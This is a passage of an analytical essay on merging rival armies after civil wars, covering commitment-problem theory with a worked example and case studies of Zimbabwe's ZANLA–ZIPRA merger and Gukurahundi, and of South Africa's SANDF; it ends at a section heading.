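# Merging rival armies after civil war, and whether rival AI developers could do the same

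## Why former enemies merge their armies

When a civil war ends in a negotiated peace, the two sides often agree to combine their forces into a single national army. Political scientists call this military integration, in which members of both forces take positions similar to those they held before. A rebel colonel becomes a colonel in the national army, on a state salary, and may share a headquarters with officers who were shelling the colonel's men a few months earlier. Governments and rebels have tried it in Zimbabwe, South Africa, Mozambique, Lebanon, Bosnia and many other places. Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, cite a count in which nearly 40 percent of the peace settlements for the 128 civil wars of 1945 to 2006 included some form of it. The count covers only what the parties promised, and Krebs and Licklider know of no systematic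 cross-national evidence on how many of those promises the parties kept.

The words "similar positions" in the definition separate integration from ordinary recruitment. Licklider (2013) points out in *Merging Competing Militaries After Civil Wars* that the winners of a civil war may let many former enemies enlist over the years, but don't usually give them back their old ranks. Integration carries part of the other side's hierarchy into the new force. It mostly comes out of a bargain, though it can also follow an outright victory, as in Rwanda after 1994. Bargains have become more common. Licklider counts over twenty negotiated ends to civil wars between 1989 and 2013, and suggests that the end of the Cold War helped, because governments that lost a superpower's backing found quick victories harder to win.

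Merging rival armies seems strange at first, as Licklider, who organised a comparison of eleven merged armies, acknowledges. People who have been killing one another have to live in the same barracks, with guns. The argument for merging is that the obvious alternative looks very bad to the side that would have to go home unarmed.

### What disarming costs the rebels

Civil wars seldom end by agreement. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. Yet enemies in a civil war can sometimes agree on terms. The sides held formal peace talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied. According to Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, four of the 17 produced no settlement, eight produced a settlement that the sides carried out,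 and five (Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda) produced a settlement but returned to war. The Chinese Communists and Nationalists had even agreed on a coalition government and a fully integrated army.

Peace can therefore fail even after the sides have settled what they were fighting about. Walter's explanation is based on what happens to the armies. Two states that make peace each keep an army behind a border, so if one cheats, the other can still defend itself about as well as before. Peace within a country is supposed to leave one state with one army, so the sides have to give up their separate forces. One side can then cheat by launching a surprise attack on people who have just handed in their weapons. Or, if it holds the ministries and the police, it can turn the country into a one-party state without any shooting, because nobody else has the means to resist.

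This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Even if the government is sincere today, the rebels still have to consider what it may do in three years. Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008) argue in *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination* that rebels who demobilise lose the bargaining power that won them the deal, so the government can then go back on its promises. Rebels who see this coming are slow to stop fighting and quick to take up arms again. Glassmyer and Sambanis note that more than a third of civil wars restart within a few years.

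Walter thinks the two sides can't safely disarm a little at a time, even if each step is conditional on the other side's, and gives three reasons. First, however slow the schedule, it ends with the partisan armies gone, so at some point a side can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. Second, even a plan that is 95 percent safe carries a chance of annihilation that few leaders will accept. Third, the new courts, police and ministries meant to protect everyone have no track record, and their first staff are former government and rebel officials with old loyalties.

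James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that disarmament has to be central to this problem. In a footnote to *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) asks why rebels could not keep their guns and merely agree not to use them, though he grants that many settlements did require disarmament and had serious trouble with it. In his own model the rebels never disarm. A government suffers a temporary shock, such as a coup, a slump or the loss of foreign aid, and while weak would gladly grant a rebellious region autonomy. The rebels expect it to take the autonomy back once it recovers, so they fight while they can. Fearon's and Walter's explanations both involve a shift in relative power that everyone can see coming. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism underlies several seemingly different explanations of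 war, and that the shift leads to war when it is both large and fast.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The set-up simplifies one from Powell's handbook chapter *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. One side makes all the offers, and the other accepts or fights. The two can divide this year's benefits but cannot make a binding agreement about next year's.

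Suppose control of the state is worth 100 a year. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning a payment due next year is worth nine tenths of the same payment now. An income of 1 a year for ever, starting today, is then worth 10, so permanent control of the state is worth 1,000. A war would settle for good who holds the state. The rebels would win with probability 0.4, and the damage would reduce each side's income by 10 a year from then on. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 a year to the rebels, or 300 in total, and 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 a year to the government, or 500 in total. War wastes the remaining 200. Any permanent split that gave the rebels between 30 and 50 a year would leave at least one side better off than fighting and neither worse off.

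Now suppose the rebels disarm during the first year, so that their chance in any later war drops to 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to them. The government can promise them 40 a year forever, but from the second year on it can offer nothing, and they will have no better option than to accept. It can win them over only by paying in advance, while they still have their weapons. But it has at most 100 to give in the first year, which is less than the 300 needed to win them over, so the rebels fight and the 200 is lost.

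This does not depend on the government's making all the offers. Let the rebels be such good negotiators that after disarming they capture everything that peace saves. The government could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 a year by fighting a disarmed opponent, or 800 in all, and it will never settle for less. That leaves the rebels at most 200 from the second year on, worth 180 today, and with the first year's 100 they reach 280, still short of 300. Powell states the general condition for a breakdown like this:

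δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the side growing stronger can secure by fighting, M₂ is what its opponent can secure, B is the value of the whole prize and δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side measures how far power shifts from one year to the next, and the right-hand side is what the two save by not fighting. In the example the shift is 0.9 × 800 − 500 = 220 and the saving is 200.

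A merged army changes the left-hand side. Suppose that the rebels take posts in a joint force instead of going home, and that this leaves them a chance q of winning if the deal breaks down later. From the second year they can enforce 100q − 10 a year, and that stream is worth 9(100q − 10) today. With the government again making the offers, a deal is possible if

100 + 9(100q − 10) ≥ 300,

which requires q to be at least about 0.32. At q = 0.35 the rebels can enforce 25 a year later on, worth 225 now, so they need 75 in the first year to make up the 300. The government keeps 25 in the first year and 75 a year afterwards, a total of 700 against the 500 it could expect from war.

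The rebels need to keep at least about four fifths of the chance they had at the height of the war, and a merger that leaves them with q = 0.3 fails just as disarmament did. Giving a few rebel generals ceremonial posts is not enough.

Rebels may also fight if they expect to lose their share of the army suddenly, but they can lose all of it peacefully if it shrinks slowly. Suppose everyone can see that the government will purge the rebel officers in the year after the merger, cutting q from 0.35 to 0.1 at once. Fighting before the purge is worth 250 to the rebels and the government can offer at most 100, so they fight, this time from inside the new army. If q instead falls over successive years, from 0.35 to 0.27 to 0.18 to 0.1, the government can keep the peace by paying 75, 97, 98 and 80 in the first four years and nothing after that. The rebels accept each offer because accepting is as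 good for them as fighting at that moment.

The same sums suggest that slow disarmament could work without any merger, which seems to contradict Walter. I think they disagree because Walter makes two assumptions that the example does not. She assumes that a side becomes defenceless suddenly, at some point in the schedule, rather than weakening gradually, and that leaders give even a small risk of death great weight.

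### When the loser can expect worse than nothing

In the example, rebels who are cheated end up with nothing, but real losers may be killed or imprisoned. *Civil war termination* (Fearon and Laitin, 2008) builds its model around that prospect. In the model, a government and a rebel group can try power sharing at any time. Power sharing means rules that guarantee each former side a part in government, territory, the economy or the armed forces. The attempt always collapses at once into control by one side, and each side's chance of taking control equals the share it was offered, so a group offered 30 percent of the government has a 30 percent chance of ending up with all of it. The winner can then eliminate the loser for good, at a cost k.

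Three broken promises lock together here. Neither side can promise not to grab everything. The winner cannot promise to spare the loser. And a loser who survives cannot promise not to restart the war, which is exactly why the winner has reason not to spare it. Fearon and Laitin call this murderous intent "a matter of prudence rather than passion". Where elimination pays, the two sides will attempt to share power only if

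2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ),

where c is each side's cost from a period of fighting, p the chance that the period ends in stalemate, d the loss per period from being eliminated, and δ again the discount factor. A costlier war makes sharing more attractive, as one would expect. A likelier stalemate usually makes it less attractive, which is odder, since mediators tend to hope that stalemate will bring people to the table. The reason is that as long as the stalemate lasts, neither side is at the other's mercy.

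Sharing is stable only if k is large enough that the winner prefers to leave the loser alone. Fearon and Laitin have in mind rebels with good guerrilla terrain or strong local support. A merged army might have a similar effect, because a party with its own people in the chain of command is harder to eliminate, but they do not argue this. They list attempts to combine forces among the moments of danger, because a side that has half dissolved its army into a joint one is exposed if the other cheats. The same merger could expose a party while it is under way and protect it once complete.

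Their assumption that sharing collapses immediately is a deliberate simplification, but in the record they compiled, power sharing was rare and sometimes temporary. Of 70 finished wars for control of a central government, 9 ended in power sharing, and at least 3 of those arrangements (Cambodia, Laos and Zimbabwe) later gave way to control by one side. Settlements were somewhat more common in regional wars. Rebels obtained substantial autonomy by agreement in 11 of 48, perhaps because a region can keep some forces of its own.

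Zimbabwe also appears on Walter's list, as a success, because the settlement ended the war for at least five years. The two verdicts are compatible because a war can stay over after the sharing arrangement that ended it has gone. Anyone asking whether a merged army "worked" has to say whether they mean that the peace lasted or that the sharing did.

### Guarantors from outside, and a guarantee from within

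Walter's remedy is to have a third party protect each side while it is weakest. The third party must have its own stake in the peace, enough force and the will to use it, and a way to show its resolve, such as stationing troops where the fighters gather. Walter recounts that Sudan's Anya Nya rebels put off signing the Addis Ababa agreement until the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie personally guaranteed their safety.

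Outside protectors can lose power or leave, but the former enemies go on living in the same country. Walter's 1999 article therefore combines outside protection during demobilisation with political, military or territorial guarantees inside the new state. A merged army is a military guarantee. Glassmyer and Sambanis doubt that merging armies has worked so far, but they describe the hope behind it as a self-enforcing agreement, one that holds because whichever side broke it would lose too much.

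The fighters may not always choose this guarantee for themselves. Hartzell (2014), in *Mixed Motives?*, tested several explanations for the growing number of settlements that include a merger. According to Licklider, she found that outside involvement was the best single predictor. Mediators may be recommending what they know how to deliver. Or the wars that attract mediators may be those where neither side dares to disarm, in which case the commitment problem would explain both the mediation and the merger.

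### How far a merger goes

Even a generous merger leaves most fighters outside the army, because a country coming out of a civil war usually needs fewer soldiers than the two sides had between them. Licklider finds that integration absorbs relatively few people. The rest go through demobilisation, their formal release into civilian life. Before that, they often spend weeks or months at an assembly point, a supervised camp where fighters gather after a ceasefire to be disarmed, released or taken into the new force.

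What those few get varies enormously. Glassmyer and Sambanis complain that "military integration" is a catch-all for policies that work in quite different ways. Krebs and Licklider bring some order to it by separating three dimensions, which together give the depth of integration:

- the balance of total numbers, or whether one side supplies most of the soldiers;
- the mixing of units, or whether former enemies serve together or in formations of their own;
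- the sharing of senior command, or whether one group holds most of the top posts.

A merged army can be balanced in its ranks but not in its senior command. If half the soldiers are former rebels but every general comes from the old government force, the rebels would have reason to feel they had little say. One common answer is a quota, which reserves a fixed share of posts for each former side or community. Burundi split its army evenly between two groups. Licklider observes that simple formulas like this often worked better than shares based on population, which people could dispute.

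The hardest choice is whether to mix former enemies within units. Under integration by individuals, the new army breaks up the old formations and puts former enemies in the same platoons. Under integration by units, it takes in whole formations and keeps their members and commanders together. In the worked example, a rebel battalion that stays intact under its own commander keeps q high because it could fight immediately, but this also makes it easier to restart the war. A rebel soldier placed alone among former opponents has no unit to fall back on.

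Rebels can protect themselves by keeping their own units, or by making the army hard to use against them. If every platoon contains members of both sides, an order to attack one side's villages has to be carried out partly by soldiers who come from them, and may split the army before it harms anyone else. Mixing reduces both a side's ability to fight back and its opponent's ability to attack, and which effect is larger probably depends on who commands the army. Nine of the eleven armies in Licklider's comparison integrated soldiers individually, while Sudan and Bosnia kept separate units. He calls mixing riskier but more likely to produce a cohesive army eventually.

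### Five claims about how it could keep the peace

Reassurance about a future attack is only one of the benefits people have claimed for merged armies. Licklider proposed five possible mechanisms to look for in the eleven case studies, and Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *United They Fall*, later assessed most of them sceptically. The mechanisms are separate claims, so each needs its own evidence.

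One explanation is that joining a merged army is a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would be unwilling to do it. A leader who joins risks being betrayed by the enemy and losing followers to a rival who calls the move treason. The other side sees the leader accept those risks and concludes that the wish for peace is real. This works only if a leader planning a new war would refuse the same risks. If commanders can leave with their men and weapons whenever they like, an insincere leader would join too, and the other side would learn nothing. A signal also helps only when the sides are uncertain about each other, and in the worked example each side knows everything about the other and they fight anyway. Fearon argues that after a few years of war the fighters do know each other's strength and resolve pretty well. It is less clear whether they know each other's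 plans for the peace.

The claim about mutual security is the closest to the commitment problem. An army with members of every faction should threaten each of them less, while being strong enough to deal with militias that reject the settlement. Evidence for this would be former enemies giving up their private forces because they trusted the joint one, or an army protecting a community its old commanders used to attack. Both conditions matter, because an army balanced so carefully that it can never act would not protect anyone.

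Another reason to merge armies is to give fighters jobs. Unemployed fighters are easy recruits for a spoiler, a leader or group that uses violence to wreck a peace settlement. As Licklider puts it in Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (2017), a spoiler cannot easily hire a soldier who is drawing army pay. The size of this effect depends on how many posts there are and whether they go to the men most likely to fight again. Glassmyer and Sambanis suspect that military integration works more through these economic benefits than through security. If they are right, civilian job schemes could be a substitute for integration.

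A merged army may also be a national symbol. If people who were recently killing one another can drill and eat together, civilians may conclude that they too can share a school or a town council. On this claim, only the army's existence matters, so it could fail completely as a protector and still succeed as a symbol. Testing the claim would require evidence of what civilians believe and do, and opinions about the army, even those of experts, are a poor substitute.

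The last claim is that the negotiations themselves build trust. Deciding who will command which brigade is about as hard a subject as two enemies can discuss, and leaders who manage it may then trust each other enough to settle land or elections. This is hard to test, because leaders who already trusted each other would also find the talks easier. If the claim is right, the resulting army hardly matters, since, as Licklider notes, the two sides could equally well negotiate to have no army at all, as in Costa Rica.

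## Zimbabwe: one partner takes over the merged army

Zimbabwe formed its army by merging three forces that had fought over Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in 1965 to avoid giving the black majority equal rights. White officers commanded the government's forces, though many of the soldiers were black. Two guerrilla armies fought the government. The Zimbabwe African National Liberation Army (ZANLA) belonged to Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU, and the Zimbabwe People's Revolutionary Army (ZIPRA) belonged to Joshua Nkomo's party, ZAPU.

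*The Creation and Early Development of the Zimbabwe Defence Forces (ZDF) 1980-93* (Stapleton, 2021) describes two guerrilla armies with little in common apart from their enemy. ZANLA had Chinese backing and bases in Mozambique. It recruited mostly from the Shona, the country's largest ethnic group, and put more effort into gaining villagers' support, by persuasion or force, than into fighting the Rhodesians. ZIPRA had Soviet backing and bases in Zambia. It recruited mainly in Matabeleland, the south-western region where the Ndebele are the majority, and built a conventional brigade for an eventual invasion. At the end of the war, ZANLA had more men, but ZIPRA's were better trained. The two armies had also clashed with each other in the late 1970s, when ZANLA moved into the south-west.

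The British-sponsored Lancaster House agreement of 1979 ended the war and provided for elections. The guerrillas were to gather at assembly points while the Rhodesian forces returned to their bases. It contained nothing about the postwar army. Nkomo kept raising the subject at the talks because he had fewer fighters, mostly from an ethnic minority, and expected Mugabe's ZANLA to dominate any new force. The negotiators left the matter to whoever won the election. Mugabe's party won 57 of the 100 seats and Nkomo's ZAPU won 20. ZAPU joined a coalition government but entered the merger without a promised share of the army.

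### Equal shares and hidden reserves

The merger began badly. Kriger (2003), in *Guerrilla Veterans in Post-war Zimbabwe*, uses interviews with former guerrillas and British officers to describe a first attempt that lasted three months. In March 1980, Rhodesian instructors, with some British help, began putting 600 men from each guerrilla army through Rhodesian army training. The guerrillas believed they had earned their ranks in the war, and at one barracks they mutinied almost daily. In May about 400 of them refused to parade, and a Rhodesian battalion arrested them. A British instructor guessed that two or three of the forty ZIPRA officers he worked with would have passed the normal Rhodesian officer tests.

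Its replacement treated the three armies as equals. Commanders from all three sat on a Joint High Command, chaired by the Rhodesian general Peter Walls, which oversaw their separate command structures. The government planned to keep 35,000 of the 65,000 soldiers and demobilise the rest. The British Military Advisory and Training Team (BMATT), which later advised on South Africa's merger too, arrived in April 1980 with 35 people and grew to 167 in 1981. According to Stapleton, it assessed and trained 450 prospective officers and NCOs from each guerrilla army, chosen by their own side. Kriger gives about 150 from each, which may refer to a single intake. A typical officer course took ten men from each of the three armies and lasted a month. Guerrilla commanders from colonel upwards kept their rank without a test, and ordinary guerrillas joined new battalions that were half ZANLA and half ZIPRA.

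Walls resigned in mid-1980 (in June according to Stapleton, in August according to Kriger) after Mugabe refused to make him a full general. Walls estimated that 60 percent of the white officers and NCOs had also resigned by August. Their resignations opened posts for guerrillas, who competed with each other for them.

ZIPRA did better in this competition because more of its officers had conventional training, and its men took most of the command posts in the first nine battalions. In November 1980 a quota replaced selection by merit. If a battalion's commander came from ZIPRA, his deputy came from ZANLA, and the next battalion reversed the order. The same pattern applied down the ranks. Some accounts credit Mugabe with the rule, but Rupert Smith, then BMATT's deputy commander, told Kriger that it was Smith's own idea. ZIPRA officers resented the quota because it took away posts they were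 winning on ability, though it still gave ZIPRA more than its proportional share, since ZANLA had a far larger army.

Both guerrilla armies wanted their best officers to compete for posts in the merged army, but they also kept troops back in case the merger failed. ZIPRA held a trained conventional force together at its Gwaai River Mine camp. Undeclared units kept arriving from Mozambique and Angola, and after fighting broke out in November 1980 both sides recruited new men, often sending them into the merger ahead of their veterans. BMATT's first commander recalled that nobody would declare their forces "till you were confident that the other side would not do you in". In April 1981 the assembly points held 65,000 armed men, three times as many as at the time of the election, even though new battalions had been leaving for months. Estimates of the finished army's size range from 60,000 to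 80,000, around twice the number planned.

Holding troops back made sense for an army that feared betrayal. But outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden reserve is meant for defence or for a coup, and ZIPRA later suffered because of this.

### Entumbane

By the middle of 1980 the men in the assembly points were restless, living in old tents in the countryside while the Rhodesian soldiers had barracks in town. The government decided to move thousands of them into requisitioned houses in Chitungwiza, near the capital, and in Entumbane, a township of Bulawayo, the main city of Matabeleland. The men kept their personal weapons, and ZANLA and ZIPRA men who still belonged to separate armies became neighbours. BMATT's first commander called the decision "a question of balancing risks". The government feared a mutiny in the camps, and civil war if all of ZIPRA stayed in Matabeleland and all of ZANLA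 in the Shona areas.

ZANLA and ZIPRA fought each other at Entumbane in November 1980 and again in February 1981. Stapleton dates the fighting only to February and describes it as a ZIPRA rebellion over delays, poor conditions and favouritism towards ZANLA, fed by rumours that ZIPRA men vanished once they joined the new army. This fairly describes what ZIPRA's men feared by then, but it omits the November fighting, in which ZANLA surprised ZIPRA by using heavy weapons. The February fighting also spread into battalions that had already merged, and the army later disbanded two of them.

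Former Rhodesian units put the fighting down. Mugabe had kept them largely intact, reportedly because he thought he might need them, and no other formation could yet do the job. Within a year of independence, the army that both guerrilla forces had fought against was keeping the peace between them. But its officers were leaving at short notice, and nobody had arranged for anyone else to keep the peace. A judge, Enoch Dumbutshena, investigated the violence, but the government never published his report.

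The clashes sped up the merger. BMATT reached its peak size, and 36 of the 46 new battalions formed in the six months after February. By August 1981 the merger was formally complete. ZANLA supplied 60 percent of the soldiers and of the officers, ZIPRA 30 to 35 percent, and the former Rhodesian army the rest. A Rhodesian general headed the defence forces, ZANLA's Rex Nhongo commanded the army, and ZIPRA's Lookout Masuku was his deputy. On paper the merger was deep, with former enemies serving in the same battalions and all three armies represented in the top command.

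### A brigade outside the merger

That same month Mugabe announced a new formation, 5 Brigade, which he said would defend the country against South Africa. North Korea sent 106 instructors to train it.

Stapleton traces this arrangement to a visit Mugabe made to North Korea in October 1981, but that is two months after the announcement. Mugabe took office in April 1980, so if Stapleton has the month right, the visit must have been in October 1980. The year matters for explaining the brigade because Stapleton thinks the ZIPRA rebellion of February 1981 probably influenced Mugabe's decision to accept North Korean help. If the deal dates from October 1980, Mugabe made it before that rebellion, and even before the first shots at Entumbane.

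The brigade had about 3,500 men, nearly all ZANLA veterans. Every soldier had six hours of political instruction a week, and officers had another three on Saturday mornings. Former guerrillas from both sides told Kriger that many of 5 Brigade's commanders were ZANLA men who had failed the educational tests for officers in the merged army and would have had to enter it as privates. The brigade answered only to the prime minister and stood outside the normal chain of command, according to Mashingaidze's chapter *The 1987 Zimbabwe National Unity Accord and Its Aftermath* in *From National Liberation to Democratic Renaissance in Southern Africa*.

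With 5 Brigade, Mugabe could bypass the protection that mixed battalions offer a minority without dissolving any of them. He also created a Presidential Guard in February 1981, and the ruling party's part-time militia had grown to around 20,000 members by the mid-1980s. British officials warned privately that the militia and the new brigade might undo some of the effect of demobilisation.

The coalition broke up in February 1982, when the government announced that it had found large stores of weapons on properties linked to ZAPU and near ZIPRA's old camps. Mugabe treated them as proof of a planned coup and dismissed Nkomo. In March the authorities arrested Masuku, the merged army's deputy commander, and Dumiso Dabengwa, who had been ZIPRA's other representative on the Joint High Command. ZIPRA had probably kept some of the weapons as insurance. The Catholic Commission for Justice and Peace,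 in a 1997 report that Nehanda Radio's *Gukurahundi Massacres* reprints in part, found that South African agents had arranged for others to be planted. The government already knew about the caches before the announcement. Kriger writes that Mugabe, Nkomo and Dabengwa had sat on a committee early in 1982 to decide what to do about them. The High Court acquitted Masuku and Dabengwa in April 1983, but the government immediately detained them again. Masuku was gravely ill when he was released in March 1986, and he died the next month.

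ZIPRA soldiers held a third of the army's officer posts, but this gave them little power. Only two battalions mutinied after the arrests. A BMATT document records that the Mechanised Battalion, a well-trained unit with equal numbers from each of the three armies, lost all of its roughly 250 ZIPRA members in August 1982. One ZIPRA colonel told Kriger that "a ZANLA is more powerful than a colonel." He had ordered a court martial for two officers over an attempted rape in a hospital ward, but the two became majors and the case ended.

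Many ZIPRA men, possibly thousands, deserted with their guns. Interviews in the Catholic Commission's report suggest that most fled because they feared for their lives. Six left after their company commander announced that he would begin by killing the "dissidents" in his own company, meaning the former ZIPRA men. Those who took to the bush attacked state officials and foreign tourists. They were few, short of ammunition and without leadership from ZAPU, but their existence gave the government a reason to send in 5 Brigade. At the brigade's passing-out parade in December 1982, its commander, Perence Shiri, told his men to deal with dissidents and added, "We have them here at this parade."

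5 Brigade entered Matabeleland North in January 1983 and left Matabeleland South in late 1984. It mostly targeted civilians: ZAPU officials, civil servants, people who had once crossed into Botswana, and ordinary villagers. Soldiers burned houses and crops, forced villagers to sing ZANU songs in Shona through the night, and beat and executed people in public. Other army units also took part. Stapleton puts the death toll in Matabeleland and parts of the neighbouring Midlands province at about 20,000 between 1983 and 1987. The operation was called Gukurahundi, a Shona word for the early rain that washes away the chaff, and Zimbabweans now use the name for the killings.

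The violence ended with the Unity Accord of 22 December 1987, which dissolved ZAPU into the ruling party and gave ZAPU's leaders senior posts. By the end of the decade ZIPRA's share of the officers had dropped below 20 percent, and its men seldom rose above lieutenant-colonel.

The war between the guerrillas and the Rhodesians never restarted, so Walter could count the settlement as a success. The later killings came from a quarrel between two groups that had been on the same side of that war, so a test based only on whether the old war resumed doesn't count them.

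### Why the merger failed ZIPRA

Kriger argues that integration and the talk of reconciliation were "no more than a cover" for the ruling party's effort to gain control of the army. On this account, treating all guerrillas as equals brought ZIPRA's fighters into the army or sent them home, and once they no longer had a force of their own, the party turned on them. The timing is consistent with this, since the party knew about the arms caches beforehand but acted on them only after integration and the disarming of ZIPRA were over. Its response to the acquittals also suggests that it cared more about keeping ZIPRA's commanders locked up than about what they had done. If the North Korean deal dates from October 1980, it is further evidence, because Mugabe would have been arranging a force of his own when the merger had barely started.

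Some of the evidence fits Kriger's account less well, since a party that had intended from the beginning to eliminate ZIPRA had little reason to give it half the battalion commands or to make Masuku deputy commander of the army. Fear may explain much of what Kriger attributes to ambition. Mashingaidze notes that after the election ZANU worried that ZAPU, surprised by its defeat, would use its troops still abroad to take power by other means. A leader with that fear would build a loyal brigade just as quickly as one who wanted a one-party state, and in Mugabe's case the two motives are hard to separate. They also reinforced each other, because each sign of ZANU's distrust gave ZIPRA another reason to keep its weapons.

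Stapleton puts more weight on circumstances. There was no agreement about the army, ZANLA outnumbered ZIPRA, ZANU had won the election, and the white officers who might have kept the army out of politics were leaving. By late 1981 ZIPRA was running out of men to contribute, and one of the three battalions then forming was entirely ZANLA. South Africa made all of this worse because it wanted to weaken a neighbour that supported its opponents. Its agents bombed the air force's new jets in July 1982, and it armed a rebel group known as Super ZAPU.

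These conditions made it easy for ZANU to take over the army, but they don't show that it had to. South Africa launched Super ZAPU at the end of 1982, months after the arrests of Masuku and Dabengwa, and the group attracted little support. South Africa's influence seems to have mattered more in the arms caches, if its agents really did plant some of them. There was also no written agreement on ZIPRA's share of the army. Nkomo was surely right to want one, but it probably wouldn't have saved ZIPRA. The government ignored an acquittal by its own High Court, so it was unlikely to honor a clause about officer ratios. ZIPRA needed someone who could enforce the clause, and by 1982 there was no one who could.

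*The Civil War Roots of Military Domination in Zimbabwe* (Jackson, 2011) also follows the path from military integration to one-party control, and connects it to a more general pattern. After a settlement, tensions often arise between former allies over how to share the spoils, rather than between the two sides that fought the war. This helps explain why the deadly conflict in Zimbabwe was between ZANLA and ZIPRA, while most white officers resigned and left. The two guerrilla armies were only loosely allies, though, since they had been killing each other before there were any spoils to share.

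Kriger calls the British team, BMATT, "an important accomplice" in the party's pursuit of a loyal army. It let guerrilla leaders choose their own officers, it gave ZANLA posts that ZIPRA would have won on merit, and as far as Kriger knows it never publicly protested against the attacks on ZIPRA. The criticism about posts seems the weakest, because Kriger accepts that neither Mugabe nor Nhongo would have tolerated an officer corps dominated by ZIPRA. The likely alternative to parity was therefore a worse deal for ZIPRA or no merger.

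BMATT did sometimes use its influence on ZIPRA's behalf. In mid-1982 Nhongo proposed to demobilise every ZIPRA officer. BMATT's commander told the defence minister that this would alarm the soldiers and lose the army its supporters abroad, and the minister dropped the idea. BMATT also claims to have stopped a raid on refugee camps in Botswana within hours of its launch. Both accounts come from BMATT's own commander. Neither kind of intervention helped the people in Matabeleland. BMATT had fewer than two hundred advisers, who could argue against a decision but had no force to prevent it. Their influence depended on their good access to the prime minister, and speaking out might have lost them that access.

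### The army and the party since 1987

The officers who had taken over the army became powerful within the ruling party. In 2002 the commander of the defence forces and Shiri, who by then commanded the air force, announced that they would accept only a president who had fought in the liberation war, which ruled out the main opposition candidate. Stapleton lists several reasons for the officers' loyalty to the party, including farms and illegal diamonds, and thinks that commanders who had directed the killings of the 1980s also feared prosecution if the party lost power.

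They were less loyal to Mugabe himself. In November 2017, shortly after Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, troops took control of the state and removed Mugabe. Mnangagwa became president, and Constantine Chiwenga, the general who led the coup, became vice-president. The merger was meant to put three armies under one civilian government, but the merged army could now choose who led that government.

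Mnangagwa, who is now in charge of redress for the killings, chaired the Joint High Command after Walls. As minister of state security, he told a rally in Matabeleland in April 1983 that those who collaborated with dissidents would have their days on earth cut short.

Earlier attempts achieved little. When the Catholic Commission's report proposed a $50 million fund for survivors, Mugabe accused its authors of "mischief making" (*Leader Won't Break Silence About Zimbabwe's Violent Past*, The Christian Science Monitor). A peace and reconciliation commission set up in 2013 left many survivors disillusioned as its ten-year term ran out (*‘Gukurahundi’ genocide survivors struggle for closure in Zimbabwe*, Global Voices, 2023).

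Mnangagwa launched a new programme of community hearings in July 2024, but the hearings did not begin until 2025, after long delays. Traditional chiefs preside and hear testimony in private. The state-owned Herald's *Gukurahundi outreach records 22 486 testimonies signalling trust in Government healing initiative* reports 22,486 testimonies from Matabeleland's two provinces. Victims complain that the process does not hold the perpetrators to account, according to CITE's *Gukurahundi hearings begin amid calls for accountability*, and the human rights group ZimRights wants an independent commission instead. In August 2026 a councillor from the Midlands was still asking for his province's victims to be included, according to The Zimbabwean's *Midlands Gukurahundi victims fear being forgotten* (2026). Miners in his area had found human bones, and he was trying to find out what the authorities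 had done with them.

The hearings were due to end on 3 November 2026, after which the chiefs would write a report for Mnangagwa (Marimbiza 2026, *Hearings will end on Nov 3*). The government has promised payments to victims. When a journalist asked one of the leading chiefs whether the public would see the report, he answered that he couldn't say (CITE, *Govt pledges Gukurahundi payouts*).

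## South Africa: seven forces merged on the old army's terms

In South Africa the party that lost the election kept the army, at least at first, whereas in Zimbabwe the winning party had taken over the army. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, won almost 63 percent of the vote in April 1994, and Nelson Mandela became president. But negotiators had already agreed to build the new South African National Defence Force (SANDF) around the army that had defended apartheid.

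The old army, the South African Defence Force (SADF), was by far the largest of the seven. Le Roux (2005), in *The post-apartheid South African military*, describes a well-equipped conventional force that had fought for years in Angola and Namibia and had 100,000 white conscripts at its peak. Four small armies belonged to Transkei, Bophuthatswana, Venda and Ciskei, black "homelands" that the apartheid government had declared independent. The SADF had helped to set up these armies, but they were not always obedient. Between 1987 and 1991, soldiers carried out or attempted coups in all four homelands.

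The other two forces were guerrilla armies. Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), the ANC's armed wing, began with sabotage in 1961 and later attacked police stations, power plants and military bases. The Azanian People's Liberation Army (APLA) belonged to the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), a smaller rival of the ANC, and was still attacking white farms in 1993 while the other parties negotiated.

That makes seven forces, the same count as in Turner's *Working with the Enemy* (2015). In 1996 the government added the KwaZulu Self-Protection Force, which belonged to the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party whose supporters had been fighting ANC supporters. Le Roux lists it with the others, which makes eight. Leaving it out makes some sense, because Inkatha's men joined as new recruits on the lowest rank and pay.

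### What the planners agreed before the election

Officers from the rival forces planned the merger in the Joint Military Co-ordinating Committee in the months before the vote. The committee answered to the Transitional Executive Council, a multi-party body that oversaw the run-up to the election. The SADF and MK dominated the committee, and the homeland armies had little influence. The SADF had staff officers used to running complicated plans, and MK had the backing of the party expected to govern.

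The new force took over the SADF's structure, doctrine and procedures. An unnamed senior SADF officer remarked at the time that his side had got "more than 80%" of what it wanted from the committee. Rocky Williams, an MK member of the committee whom le Roux quotes, reported the remark. The figure is one participant's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits what the committee decided about the army itself. The ANC made gains in other areas, as the SANDF would answer to an elected parliament and its first minister of defence was Joe Modise, who had commanded MK.

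The interim constitution of 1993 protected both sides, though not equally. *The Formation of the South African National Defence Force*, a thesis chapter based on interviews with officers from several of the forces, sets out the main provisions. Members of the SADF and the homeland armies would keep their jobs. Guerrillas whose names appeared on an approved register would become members of the new force by law. Everyone would have to meet international standards of competence, which favoured soldiers trained in a conventional army. The ANC also agreed to an amnesty for people who fully confessed to political crimes, partly because it feared a civil war or a coup by the security forces.

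### A trial run that failed

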